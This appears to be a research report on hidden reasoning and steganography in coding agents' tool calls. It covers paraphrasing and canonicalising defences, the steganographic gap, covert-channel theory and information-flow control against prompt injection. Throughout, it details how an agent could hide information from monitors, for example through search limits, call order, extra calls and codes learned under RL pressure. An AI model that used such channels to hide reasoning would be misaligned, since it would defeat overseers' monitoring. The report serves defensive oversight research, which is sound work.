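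Tailor's result shows that an agent can use some of this entropy if it can choose freely among acceptable meanings. An upper bound alone doesn't show this.

The meaning of a tool call has to include what the tool will do, because a rewriter that changed this would change the agent's work. Searching the billing folder and searching the tax folder are different actions, even if the agent could do either first. The entropy of an agent's meanings therefore includes its choice of tools and targets and their order. The order of ten searches can carry 21.8 bits, and rewording each call separately removes none of them.

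Much of this information is visible to anyone who reads the calls. For example, if an agent suspects the billing module and searches its folder first, the call reveals that suspicion. The information that could be hidden is in choices between actions that look equally sensible.

A rewriter could also change the actions, for example by shuffling the searches. Motwani and colleagues warn that this would require detailed knowledge of the task. The agent may have chosen an order because of events that aren't in the rewriter's input, and the rewriter then can't distinguish an order the task requires from one that encodes hidden information.

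Two experiments from 2026 support the bound. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May found that ordinary paraphrasing left much of the information carried by a model's choice of reasoning steps. A paraphraser told which kind of step to make uniform removed far more. In *Hand and Brain*, Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues found that paraphrasing also failed to remove information carried by a model's choice of strategy. Having a small trusted model choose the strategy instead removed most of that information in a test where the encoding was known.

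An agent can also convey hidden information through choices outside the text of its calls. *AgenticOS* lists the timing and length of calls and whether the agent makes a call at all. For example, an agent can convey a bit by choosing whether to make one extra harmless search, even if every search looks identical. The system's designers don't think such channels can be closed completely, so they aim to make them narrow and easy to monitor.

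### Testing whether a code survived

A developer who rewrites an agent's text can't tell from accuracy alone whether the rewrite removed a hidden code. If accuracy falls, the rewriter may have damaged legitimate content, and if it stays the same, the code may have survived. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, raise these objections to the test on Claude's mathematics. They add that the newly trained models might have failed to learn a code in the original text.

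They propose comparing how much a text helps the model that wrote it with how much it helps a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. The difference is the "steganographic gap":

Δ = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

The suspected model's accuracy on a chosen task is A₁ when it can read the text and A₀ when it can't. B₁ and B₀ are the trusted model's accuracies under the same two conditions. Neither model may write out any further reasoning. Dividing Δ by A₁ − A₀ gives a normalised gap, which is 1 if the text helps only the suspected model and 0 if it helps both equally.

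Suppose the coding agent's earlier calls raise its accuracy from 40 to 80 per cent, but raise the trusted model's from 40 to only 50. The gap is 30 percentage points, or 0.75 when normalised. If rewriting the calls lowers the agent's accuracy to 50 per cent and leaves the trusted model's unchanged, the gap closes because the rewriter has removed the hidden information. The gap would also close if both models scored 80 per cent after the rewrite, but because the rewriter had translated the hidden information into a form the trusted model could use.

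The measure worked well in simple cases. Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a coin using code words instead of "heads" and "tails". The normalised gap was 0.92 between the model with the most code words and one trained without any, and close to zero when the two models compared were the same.

Other results depended heavily on the trusted model and the task. In two comparisons, the trusted model lacked two of the code words, yet the gap was 0.29 in one and 0.70 in the other. A weaker trusted model produced a negative gap when little or none of the text was in cipher, because it needed the help more than the writer did. The task mattered because the cipher changed words but left numerals readable. The gap was near zero for finding the answer to a problem but large for finding remarks about being tested.

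A text can also have a zero gap and still carry a code. In another experiment, a model learned to signal its decision on a loan application through the tone of its summary. The trusted model could read the tone too and gained twice as much from it, which gave a normalised gap of −1. The measure is designed to exclude codes that any capable model can read, but a developer might still want to know about this one.

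Anwar and colleagues also used the gap to train a paraphraser on the coin task. A paraphraser rewarded only for keeping the answer right left most of the gap. One rewarded for reducing the gap nearly eliminated it by making the text clearer to the trusted model, and the original model still benefited from the text. For a monitor, this may be more useful than deleting the hidden information, because it exposes the reasoning.

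### Code, paths and names

Rewording can break a tool call because many arguments, unlike most prose, must be exact. A file path with one wrong character points to a different file or to none. If a paraphraser changes a search for `invoice_total` to "total of the invoice", the tool will probably find no matches. A harness should therefore use fixed rules to rewrite structured fields and paraphrase only free text, such as comments.

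Program code needs a mixture of the two. A formatter can standardise spacing and line breaks without changing what a program does. It can also safely rename a variable that exists only inside one function, if it changes every use. Renaming something that other files refer to is riskier, because some of the references may be in settings files or in someone else's project. Standard names such as `v1` and `v2` would also make the code harder for both people and the agent to understand.

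The order of instructions is even harder to paraphrase. Roger and Greenblatt note that knowing whether two successive function calls can be swapped can require a deep understanding of the codebase. Even if a weak paraphraser identifies their order as a possible hidden message, it may leave them alone because it can't tell whether swapping them would break the code. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising text that is hard to paraphrase and enforcing coding standards that leave fewer optional choices.

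Deleting comments is easy, but it removes plain notes along with hidden ones, and plain notes are often a monitor's clearest evidence of what the agent was doing. A monitor should at least read the original before the harness changes it. Metere's filter, for example, runs its main detectors before the stages that reword anything.

### Rewriting only the copy in context

A harness can execute an agent's original tool call and rewrite only the copy it keeps in the context, so a bad paraphrase can't break the action. Rewriting the copy is enough for hidden reasoning, which passes from one step of the agent to the next. Metere's filter, by contrast, has to change what the agent sends because it is meant to stop information from reaching someone outside.

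Even after the harness rewrites a tool call, the tool's output can reveal the original. If the agent searches with a limit of 37 and the harness records it as 50, a list of exactly 37 results will show the real number. To prevent this, the harness would have to run the search with the standard limit or cut every list to the same length. Error messages can also expose the original call, since they often quote the command that failed. A script saved to disk keeps its original comments and names, and the agent will see them again when it opens the file.

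A copy that differs from the original can also mislead the agent. If a variable is named `v1` in the context but `total` in the file, the agent's next edit may refer to a name that isn't in the file, and an editing tool that looks for an exact match would reject it. Rewriting the copy therefore works much better for searches than for code, because an agent rarely needs to quote a search.

The harness must also make sure the model processes the rewritten call. If the service that runs the model reuses the computation it stored for the original call, later steps could still draw on the original wording even though the visible text has changed. Reprocessing the text from the first altered token takes little compute if the harness rewrites each call as soon as the agent finishes it, but much more if it rewrites an early call after the context has grown.

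Rewriting between calls can't interrupt a calculation that begins and ends inside one call. In the packing puzzle, the strongest known example of reasoning through a hidden channel, the model wrote all its trials and its final answer in a single response, so a harness that acted only between responses would have had no effect. A long script would give an agent similar room to calculate, but a short search call would not. Roger and Greenblatt set aside hidden reasoning within a single short chain of thought for much the same reason, since paraphrasing a few tokens at a time looks difficult. They suggest dividing longer reasoning into pieces and paraphrasing each one before a model reads it. An agent's tool calls already divide its reasoning this way, because the harness takes over after each one.

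### Rewriting during training

Using the same rules during training would remove the reward for developing a code. If the harness runs every search with a limit of 50 and the agent always reads 50 in later steps, the number it originally wrote can't affect the outcome, so on average GRPO won't favour any number over another. Rewriting also avoids the main drawback of penalising suspicious calls, which is that the agent can gain by making its calls look innocent.

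Fixed rules take very little computing time. In Tailor's system, a turn takes about a third of a millisecond without a cryptographic proof that the agent followed the rules. With a proof on every turn, the median rises to 27.5 seconds, or about an hour and a half over 200 calls. A developer who runs the harness and trusts it wouldn't need the proofs.

Using GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase GPT-4's output added about 5 per cent to the cost at October 2023 prices and about 50 per cent to the waiting time, according to Roger and Greenblatt. The delay was that long because GPT-3.5-Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4. An agent's harness could reduce both figures by paraphrasing only the free text in its tool calls, but training requires many attempts at every task, and each attempt would add to the cost and delay.

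Rewriting also complicates the training calculation. Normally a transcript is one continuous text, so the trainer can compute the probability of every token in a single pass. With rewriting, the agent writes one version of a call and then reads another. The trainer needs the first version to adjust the tokens the agent wrote, and the second as context for everything that follows, so it may have to process a 200-call transcript in many separate pieces. The harness could avoid this by rejecting any call that isn't in standard form instead of rewriting it, as Tailor's system does. The agent would then learn to write the standard form itself. The harness would have to delete the rejected calls from the context, or they would become another place to store information.

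An agent may also perform worse when it reads altered versions of its own text. Comments on *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* mention an exploratory test in which paraphrasing Claude's reasoning while it worked reduced its performance. This doesn't show the reasoning contained a code, because the model had never had to continue from someone else's wording. One commenter suggested that some training with the paraphraser in place might restore its performance.

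Such training would also let the agent adapt to the paraphraser. Roger and Greenblatt assumed that developers would train the paraphraser after fixing the writer's weights, so the writer could not learn the paraphraser's weaknesses. If the paraphraser is present during reinforcement learning, the agent can earn more reward by getting useful information past it. According to the same comments, a paraphraser that makes predictable changes might only translate a code into another code. If it always turned numbered lists into bulleted ones and left other lists alone, the agent could learn to read the new pattern at a later step. Canonicalisation avoids this by giving every version of a call the same form, and a paraphraser can reduce the risk by varying its wording at random.

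Some evidence suggests that models find substitutes under pressure. The model that Skaf and colleagues trained kept replacing banned symbols with new ones. Anwar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which reinforcement learning first produced a code based on tone, which any model could read. After many more steps, it produced a private code. Neither experiment included a rewriter, so the effect of training against one is still a prediction.

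A coding agent can probably get information past a good paraphraser most easily by stating it in a plain comment. A comment that names the suspected module keeps its meaning when the harness rewords it, while a code hidden in the wording would probably be lost. Training with a paraphraser should therefore favour comments that a monitor can read. If the harness deleted every comment instead, training would reward the agent for whatever information it could convey through its choice and order of searches.

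## Information-flow control and the limits of confinement

A harness can standardise the form of a tool call, but it must keep whatever the task needs, and that can also carry hidden information. Computer security researchers have faced the same problem since the 1970s. A program has to communicate to be useful, and its messages can carry more information than they should. Researchers have usually limited how much gets through, because closing every channel is impractical.

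### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives private data to someone else's program. The program returns its results to the customer and sends a bill to its owner. The confinement problem is how to ensure the owner learns nothing about the data.

Lampson sorted possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places the program can write to and its owner can later read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are messages the program is supposed to send, such as the bill, whose exact amount could encode some of the data. He used "covert channel" only for things not meant to convey information at all, such as the load on the computer, which another program can detect as a slowdown. The US Department of Defense later widened the term to cover any channel a program can use to transfer information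 in violation of a system's security policy.

In Lampson's terms, a tool call is a legitimate channel, like the bill. Restricting the bill's form could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but removing it required what he called masking, in which the customer rather than the program decides what goes into the channel. The customer would work out the bill from published prices, and the program could only accept or refuse it. A harness that sets every search limit to 50 masks the limit in this way. It can't mask the search text, because deciding what to search for is the agent's job.

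Lampson also required a confined program to be memoryless, meaning that it keeps no information from one call to the next. An agent designed to reread its own tool calls does not meet this requirement.

Hiding a program's effect on the computer's load can mean slowing the program down or generating pointless disk activity. Lampson proposed a less wasteful alternative for customers willing to accept some leakage, which was to limit the capacity of the covert channels. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

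### Simmons's subliminal channel

Even a message designed for strict checking can carry hidden bits. According to Simmons's *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), the United States was considering a way in 1978 to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed digital signatures that the Soviet side could check and the American side could not forge. Those signatures turned out to have room for a hidden message, and 10 bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000. Simmons named this way of hiding a message a subliminal channel.

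Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* shows that hiding a message in a signature makes the signature easier to forge. If a message has r bits that prove its authenticity, the sender can use ℓ of them for a hidden message, which leaves r − ℓ bits of proof. With r = 20, a forger has about one chance in a million of guessing a valid signature. Hiding 5 bits raises that to about one in 33,000, without changing the open part of the message. Under reasonable conditions, even detecting the channel can be as hard as breaking the cipher behind the signature.

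The sender of a subliminal message gives up some protection against forgery, but an agent can hide a value in its search limit without a similar loss, because the exact limit serves no other purpose. The agent also has no secret key, so its code lacks the protection Simmons described.

### The Defense Department's thresholds

The Department of Defense (1985) accepted in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* that secure computers would contain some covert channels. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the criteria, classes any rate above 100 bits per second as "high", because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It classes rates below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It also recommends that, wherever possible, administrators be able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

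The Department of Defense's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985), the set of manuals that included the criteria, was withdrawn in 2000 and is now only of historical interest, but the criteria's thresholds still give a sense of scale. If the coding agent in the running example makes a search every 10 seconds, the 10.9 bits in each call's free choices come to 1.1 bits per second, close to the rate that was acceptable under the criteria.

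The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) states that no specific policy justifies these numbers. It gives two examples showing that the right threshold depends on what a system protects. In one, a computer processes up to 10,000 satellite images of about 2 million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" rate, would leak only 18 of them in an hour, which the guide considers negligible. In the other, a computer generates 64-bit encryption keys that last for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, slow enough to be ignored under the criteria, would leak a whole key in under 11 minutes.

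Hidden reasoning resembles the encryption key more than the satellite images, because a useful intermediate result can be very small. A limit on bits per second is also the wrong kind of limit, because a model's next step can wait any length of time for the value it needs. Halving the speed of an agent's calls would halve the bits per second, but the agent could still do the same calculation over the same number of calls.

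### Why noninterference fails

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave the idea of a completely closed channel a precise form in 1982. Noninterference is the property that secret inputs make no difference to what an observer can see. Let w be any sequence of inputs to a system, purge(w) the same sequence with the secret inputs removed, and out(w) everything that the observer sees. Noninterference requires

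out(w) = out(purge(w)) for every w

An observer of such a system could not even tell whether it had received any secret inputs, so no encoding could carry a message out.

For an agent, the secret input is its reasoning and the observable output is its tool call. Because a model picks its words partly at random, the condition has to compare probabilities:

P(a | r, v) = P(a | r′, v)

This must hold for every call a, every visible context v, and every two pieces of reasoning r and r′.

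If an agent met this condition, replacing its reasoning with reasoning that reached the opposite conclusion would not change the probability of any call. The agent would be just as likely to search the billing folder after ruling out billing as after deciding that the fault was there, so its reasoning could never improve its choice of calls. But agents reason in order to choose better calls, and Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment with locked files showed that this works. Noninterference between reasoning and calls must therefore fail wherever reasoning improves the calls.

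The definition has to compare different pieces of reasoning in the same context, because a purely statistical test can miss a call's dependence on the reasoning. If an agent always wrote the same reasoning in the same context, the mutual information between its reasoning and its call, given the context, would be zero. The call might still depend entirely on that reasoning, in which case replacing the reasoning would change the call.

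Noninterference can still hold for part of a call. If the harness fixes the limit, the quotation marks and the order of the arguments, the agent's reasoning can't affect them. But the search text and the folder have to depend on that reasoning.

### Releasing a bounded amount

Security researchers call the deliberate release of protected information declassification. Quantitative information flow measures how much a system releases, usually as the mutual information between the secret and what the observer sees. If the agent's reasoning has to pick one of eight equally likely folders, the tool call must release 3 bits of information about that reasoning, and a strict harness would allow only those 3 bits.

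*L3M* (2026), a design for running agents, shows how to enforce such a limit. The side of the system that holds private information sends a short request to a public side, which works on it and returns a menu of N options. The private side replies only with its choice. That reply can carry at most log₂ N bits, or one byte for a menu of 256, however much private material the private side has read.

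Limits like this reduce what a system can do. *MNC* (2026) gives agents a cumulative budget for how much they may reveal to one another about private data. Loosening the budget raised task success from 42.1 to 56.7 per cent, but also raised leakage to the strongest attacker from 0.012 to 0.048 on the system's own scale. Loosening it further increased only the leakage. When a task could not be separated from the private details, the system did better by handing the work to a trusted intermediary.

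A budget also guarantees little if it is large compared with the secret. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a local model that answers questions about private documents with help from a cloud model. Without a budget, its answers gave away a secret code in 46 of 48 attempts to extract it. In one version of the system, budgets of 4 and 16 nats both reduced this to zero. But the 16-nat budget did not guarantee that result, because the code had a million possible values, or 13.8 nats, and could have fit within the budget. The median answer used 10 nats, so a budget small enough to protect the code would also have restricted many ordinary answers.

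These systems measure information about a secret that exists before the agent starts work, whereas hidden reasoning involves something the agent works out for itself. *L3M* models an agent as a chain from the secret to the agent's state to its output, and applies the data-processing inequality, which states that processing cannot add information about the secret. An intermediate result therefore adds nothing to the measured amount. *L3M* meters files that the agent saves and reads back, but its list of metered boundaries does not include the record of calls that stays in the model's context.

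### How labels work in agent systems

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and where it may go. Recent agent systems use it mainly against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's system FIDES, which labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. Data that combines several sources takes the most restrictive label of each kind, so a summary of an untrusted public web page and a secret file is untrusted and secret.

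FIDES checks these labels before it runs a tool. It allows a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if nothing untrusted influenced the request, and it lets data leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests.

Labels spread quickly because a single untrusted email in the context makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted. To slow this, FIDES stores a restricted tool result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool without reading the contents. It can also ask an isolated model about the contents and restrict the answer to a fixed type. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, so a policy may allow it where it would block free text.

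CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced the same year, is stricter. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, explains that CaMeL separates the sequence of actions from the data they handle. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) says that CaMeL's plan can't depend on tool results that arrive as it runs, whereas FIDES can optionally read them but is then subject to restrictions.

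Kolluri and colleagues' system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES by telling the model about the labels and policies so that it can take them into account when planning. On AgentDojo, it reduced the number of actions needing human approval by up to a factor of 1.9. Users can also mark untrusted data as trusted, but Kolluri and colleagues left out an option to make secret data public because whether that is appropriate depends too much on the situation. *SPA* (2026) extends information-flow control to agents that retain information between requests.

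### What labels miss

In the running example, such labels would not reveal hidden reasoning. If the user's request and the project's files are all trusted, and the files are secret, then everything the agent writes after reading some of the files is labeled trusted and secret. A search with a limit of 20 gets the same labels as a search in which a limit of 37 stands for module 5. FIDES computes the label of the model's output from the labels of its inputs, not from what the output contains, so it always gives an honest call and a coded one the same labels. It allows both calls because they stay inside the project.

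If a developer added a label for anything that came from the agent's reasoning, the same rule for combining labels would put it on every call the agent wrote after reasoning. As with noninterference, blocking calls with that label would stop the agent from acting at all, and allowing them would leave the channel open.

Costa and colleagues did not set out to solve this problem, since they assume that the language model is trustworthy and that the danger comes from outside data. FIDES guarantees "explicit secrecy", a weaker property than noninterference. It covers secret data copied directly into a tool's output, but not information revealed by which tools the agent calls or in what order. They considered full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid an agent to do anything publicly visible after reading a secret.

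The variables in FIDES narrow the channel a little. When the model passes the name of a stored result instead of writing out text, its only choice is which of k results to use, which carries at most log₂ k bits. The harness generates the names, so the model can't hide anything in them. But FIDES keeps the model's own tool calls in the conversation, including any search limits and code comments the model wrote.

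Influence on a tool call is hard to track when no text is copied, even when the influence comes from outside the agent. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) give the example of a poisoned search result that leads an agent to use a different tool, where none of the attacker's text needs to appear in the new call. Their system, NeuroTaint, analyzes the log after a run, removes or replaces a suspected source, and estimates whether the agent would still have made the call. On their own set of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 0.522 for FIDES.

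NeuroTaint looks for outside sources, so it would find none for a value that the agent calculated itself. Cai and colleagues also exclude steganography. A developer could still adapt the method by treating the agent's earlier calls as the suspected source. This would be the replacement test for free choices, but with a judgement based on the log instead of new runs.

### Measuring influence in bits

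Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, replace fixed labels with a measurement of how much each part of a prompt influences the model's output. They argue that noninterference is too strong a goal for language models because any token may have a slight effect on any later one. Their method makes small random changes to the numbers that represent a passage inside the model and calculates how far the probabilities of the next token move. Near the original prompt, they treat the model as a simple noisy channel:

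Y = AU + N

I(U; Y) = ½ log det(I + τAAᵀ)

Here U is the random change, τ is its variance, N is noise, and A describes how strongly the output responds to U. In the second formula, the I inside the determinant is the identity matrix. If the output doesn't respond to U, A and the information are both zero.

In one example, a job applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The method attributes 82 bits of influence on the agent's recommendation to that instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the context. The instruction clearly dominated, although these figures measure sensitivity to small changes, not the length of a message.

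This method could in principle detect influence that labels can't. If an agent's next search depended strongly on the exact limit of an earlier search, that limit should show more influence than an irrelevant number normally does. But the guarantee covers only small changes to the original prompt. Replacing 37 with 20 is a larger change, and an agent using a code might respond to it differently.

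Štorek and colleagues also found that a small model can substitute for a much larger one, even one from a different family. This is useful for detecting prompt injection, because any capable model can interpret an instruction in a CV. It would probably fail for a private code that one agent had learned through reinforcement learning. A substitute that had never learned the code would be unlikely to react to the limit, so the developer would need access to the agent's own weights.

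### Asking for help without revealing code

A developer can train an agent to write its messages differently instead of filtering them. In Jiang, Shi and colleagues' *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code* (2026), a small model repairs software on a private computer and can send questions to a stronger model in the cloud. Its questions tended to include names and lines from the private code.

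Jiang and colleagues collected questions from successful repairs and had another model rewrite them, replacing private names with descriptions of what the named things do. They kept a rewrite only if it revealed fewer private names and the repair still succeeded when they reran it from the same point with the stronger model's new answer. They then trained the small model on these rewrites and on its own successful repairs.

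The trained model revealed an average of 1.20 private names per question, down from 4.42. It also asked for help more often and solved 37.6 per cent of the problems in a standard test, compared with 24.6 per cent before training. Most of that gain came from the training rather than from the help, since the trained model solved 36.2 per cent without any. Instructing the model to protect privacy had worked less well, because it asked fewer questions but revealed just as much in each, which Jiang and colleagues call "privacy by silence". When they selected training examples without the rerun, success with a different cloud model fell from 40.6 to 22.4 per cent.

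The privacy measure counts only exact copies of private names and code, so it would not detect a value hidden in the wording. Jiang and colleagues make no claim about what a reader could infer from the rest of the text, and a good rewrite deliberately keeps the technical substance in other words. The training also selects text that passes a check and still helps with the task, and these conditions might favour a hidden code.

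Such a code is unlikely here because it would be of no use to the cloud model, which has different weights and can help only if it understands the question. An agent that writes for its own later steps doesn't need to be understood by another model. A developer could add this constraint by having a different model take over at intervals and continue from the record of calls, though the second model might work less well from another model's notes.

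### Noise, delay and active wardens

Researchers who can't close a channel often add noise or delay. The National Computer Security Center's guide shows that some methods slow a system more than others. Giving new processes random identification numbers can almost remove one channel with a negligible effect on performance. Making it harder for programs to measure time precisely slowed one system by 5 to 6 per cent. Running extra processes solely to create interference can cut a typical channel's capacity by up to 75 per cent, but it slows down everything else. Designers can add long delays without slowing normal work much only in operations that legitimate programs rarely use, such as error handling.

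The US Naval Research Laboratory's pump, from the 1990s, had to balance security against performance. It passes messages from a low-security system to a high-security one, and the sender needs acknowledgements so that it doesn't send too fast. The high-security system could leak information through the timing of those acknowledgements, so the pump stores the messages and sends its own acknowledgements after random delays. A small leak remains because the average delay still has to follow the high-security system's real speed, or messages would pile up.

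Later designs are meant to make messages uniform. Traffic normalisers rewrite network packets so that optional fields have standard values. *AgenticOS* sends agents' outside requests in fixed time windows and pads outputs to fixed sizes. Metere notes that random delays only reduce a timing channel, whereas sending at a constant rate closes it.

Timing matters less when an agent communicates with itself. A model at a later step reads text and cannot directly tell how long an earlier call took unless a tool's output includes the time. Delays would therefore do more to protect outsiders' secrets than to prevent hidden reasoning.

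An active warden alters messages in transit instead of only reading them. The name comes from Simmons's puzzle about two prisoners who plan an escape through messages that a warden inspects. In a story from the Second World War, a US postal censor changed a telegram from "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The change kept the meaning but destroyed a signal and showed the recipient that someone had altered the message. A harness that paraphrases an agent's comments is also an active warden, and its changes could likewise confuse an honest reader.

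Partial noise slows a channel but rarely removes it. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can send information reliably through any effect a program has on the system, however small.

### Small messages with large effects

A low capacity may offer little protection if a short message can do damage. The pump's designers, Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz, argued in 1994 for considering the length of a damaging message as well as a channel's capacity. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) extends the argument to programs that nobody can fully inspect. The customer's only remaining guarantee is then that the leak can't exceed the channel's capacity multiplied by the number of messages, which limits how many bits leak but not how much harm they do.

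An ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging fact in a file. Two capable agents with similar knowledge might both see which fact that is, such as whether someone is likely to default on a loan, and then need only one bit to convey it. Schroeder de Witt concludes that capping capacity limits harm only if the sender isn't strategic, the two sides lack the shared knowledge to settle on such a fact, or the remaining capacity is too small even for that fact.

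This argument is theoretical, with no experiment, and concerns leaks between agents. It carries over to hidden reasoning in one respect, which is that an agent's steps share as much knowledge as any two parties could. The agent also would not have to work out which fact was worth sending, because reinforcement learning, if it produced a code at all, would tend to fill a narrow channel with the most useful values.

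### A budget over a long run

Suppose that rewriting and monitoring reduce the hidden information in an agent's calls to 0.1 bits per call. If the agent makes a call every 10 seconds, that is 0.01 bits per second, a tenth of the rate at which the Defense Department's criteria recommended auditing. Over 10,000 calls, which would take about 28 hours, it adds up to

0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 bits

The light switch that Schulz and colleagues used has two states, so an agent has to pass on one bit each time it hands the switch's position to a later step. It would need 10,000 bits, ten times the budget, to do this at every call, and exactly 1,000 to do it at every tenth call. The size of the budget alone doesn't show whether the agent could manage every tenth call, because the bits can arrive in different ways.

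In the best case for hidden reasoning, one call in ten carries a perfectly clear bit and the rest carry nothing, so the agent could update the switch 1,000 times without an error. If one call in a hundred carried 10 clear bits instead, the agent could make only 100 updates, but each could take any of 1,024 values.

The bits might also be spread evenly. Imagine that every call carries one binary signal that the harness reverses at random 31.6 per cent of the time, which leaves a capacity of 0.1 bits. If the agent updated the switch at every call and trusted what it read, the chance of having the right position after t updates would be

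½ × [1 + (1 − 2 × 0.316)ᵗ]

The chance of being right is 68 per cent after one update, 52 per cent after three and no better than guessing after five. The agent could repeat the signal in several calls and take the majority result. Eleven repetitions would make each update about 90 per cent reliable, but the chance of being right after ten updates would be only 56 per cent. The agent would have to repeat each signal about 65 times to have a 90 per cent chance of being right after 100 updates, which would take 6,500 calls.

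| How the 1,000 bits arrive | Updates in 10,000 calls | Values each update can hold |
|---|---|---|
| One clear bit in every tenth call | 1,000 | 2 |
| Ten clear bits in every hundredth call | 100 | 1,024 |
| One unreliable bit in every call, repeated 65 times | about 150 | 2 |

Some codes are more efficient than repetition, but they combine many bits into one long block. An agent tracking a switch has only one new bit to send at a time, and it can't do the next update until that bit has arrived.

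A calculation can also have more steps than updates, because a model can do some steps in its activations and write down only the result. At four steps per update, about the most that Schulz and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen model managed, 1,000 clear bits would support a calculation of 4,000 steps. As models get better at silent reasoning, the same number of bits will support longer calculations.

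A model may fail to use the bits available to it, as most models did in ordinary text, so a large total shows only that the channel has capacity. A small total is more informative if it is a reliable upper limit, because 20 bits can support at most about 20 dependable one-bit updates, however capable the model is.

A harness that enforces a budget should therefore limit each call as well as the total. Metere's filter gives each destination a running allowance that refills at a fixed rate. This limits the average, but an agent that sent nothing for a while could build up enough allowance to send several clear bits at once. If no call can carry more than 0.1 bits, the agent has to spread each value over many calls and wait for enough of them to go through before continuing its calculation.
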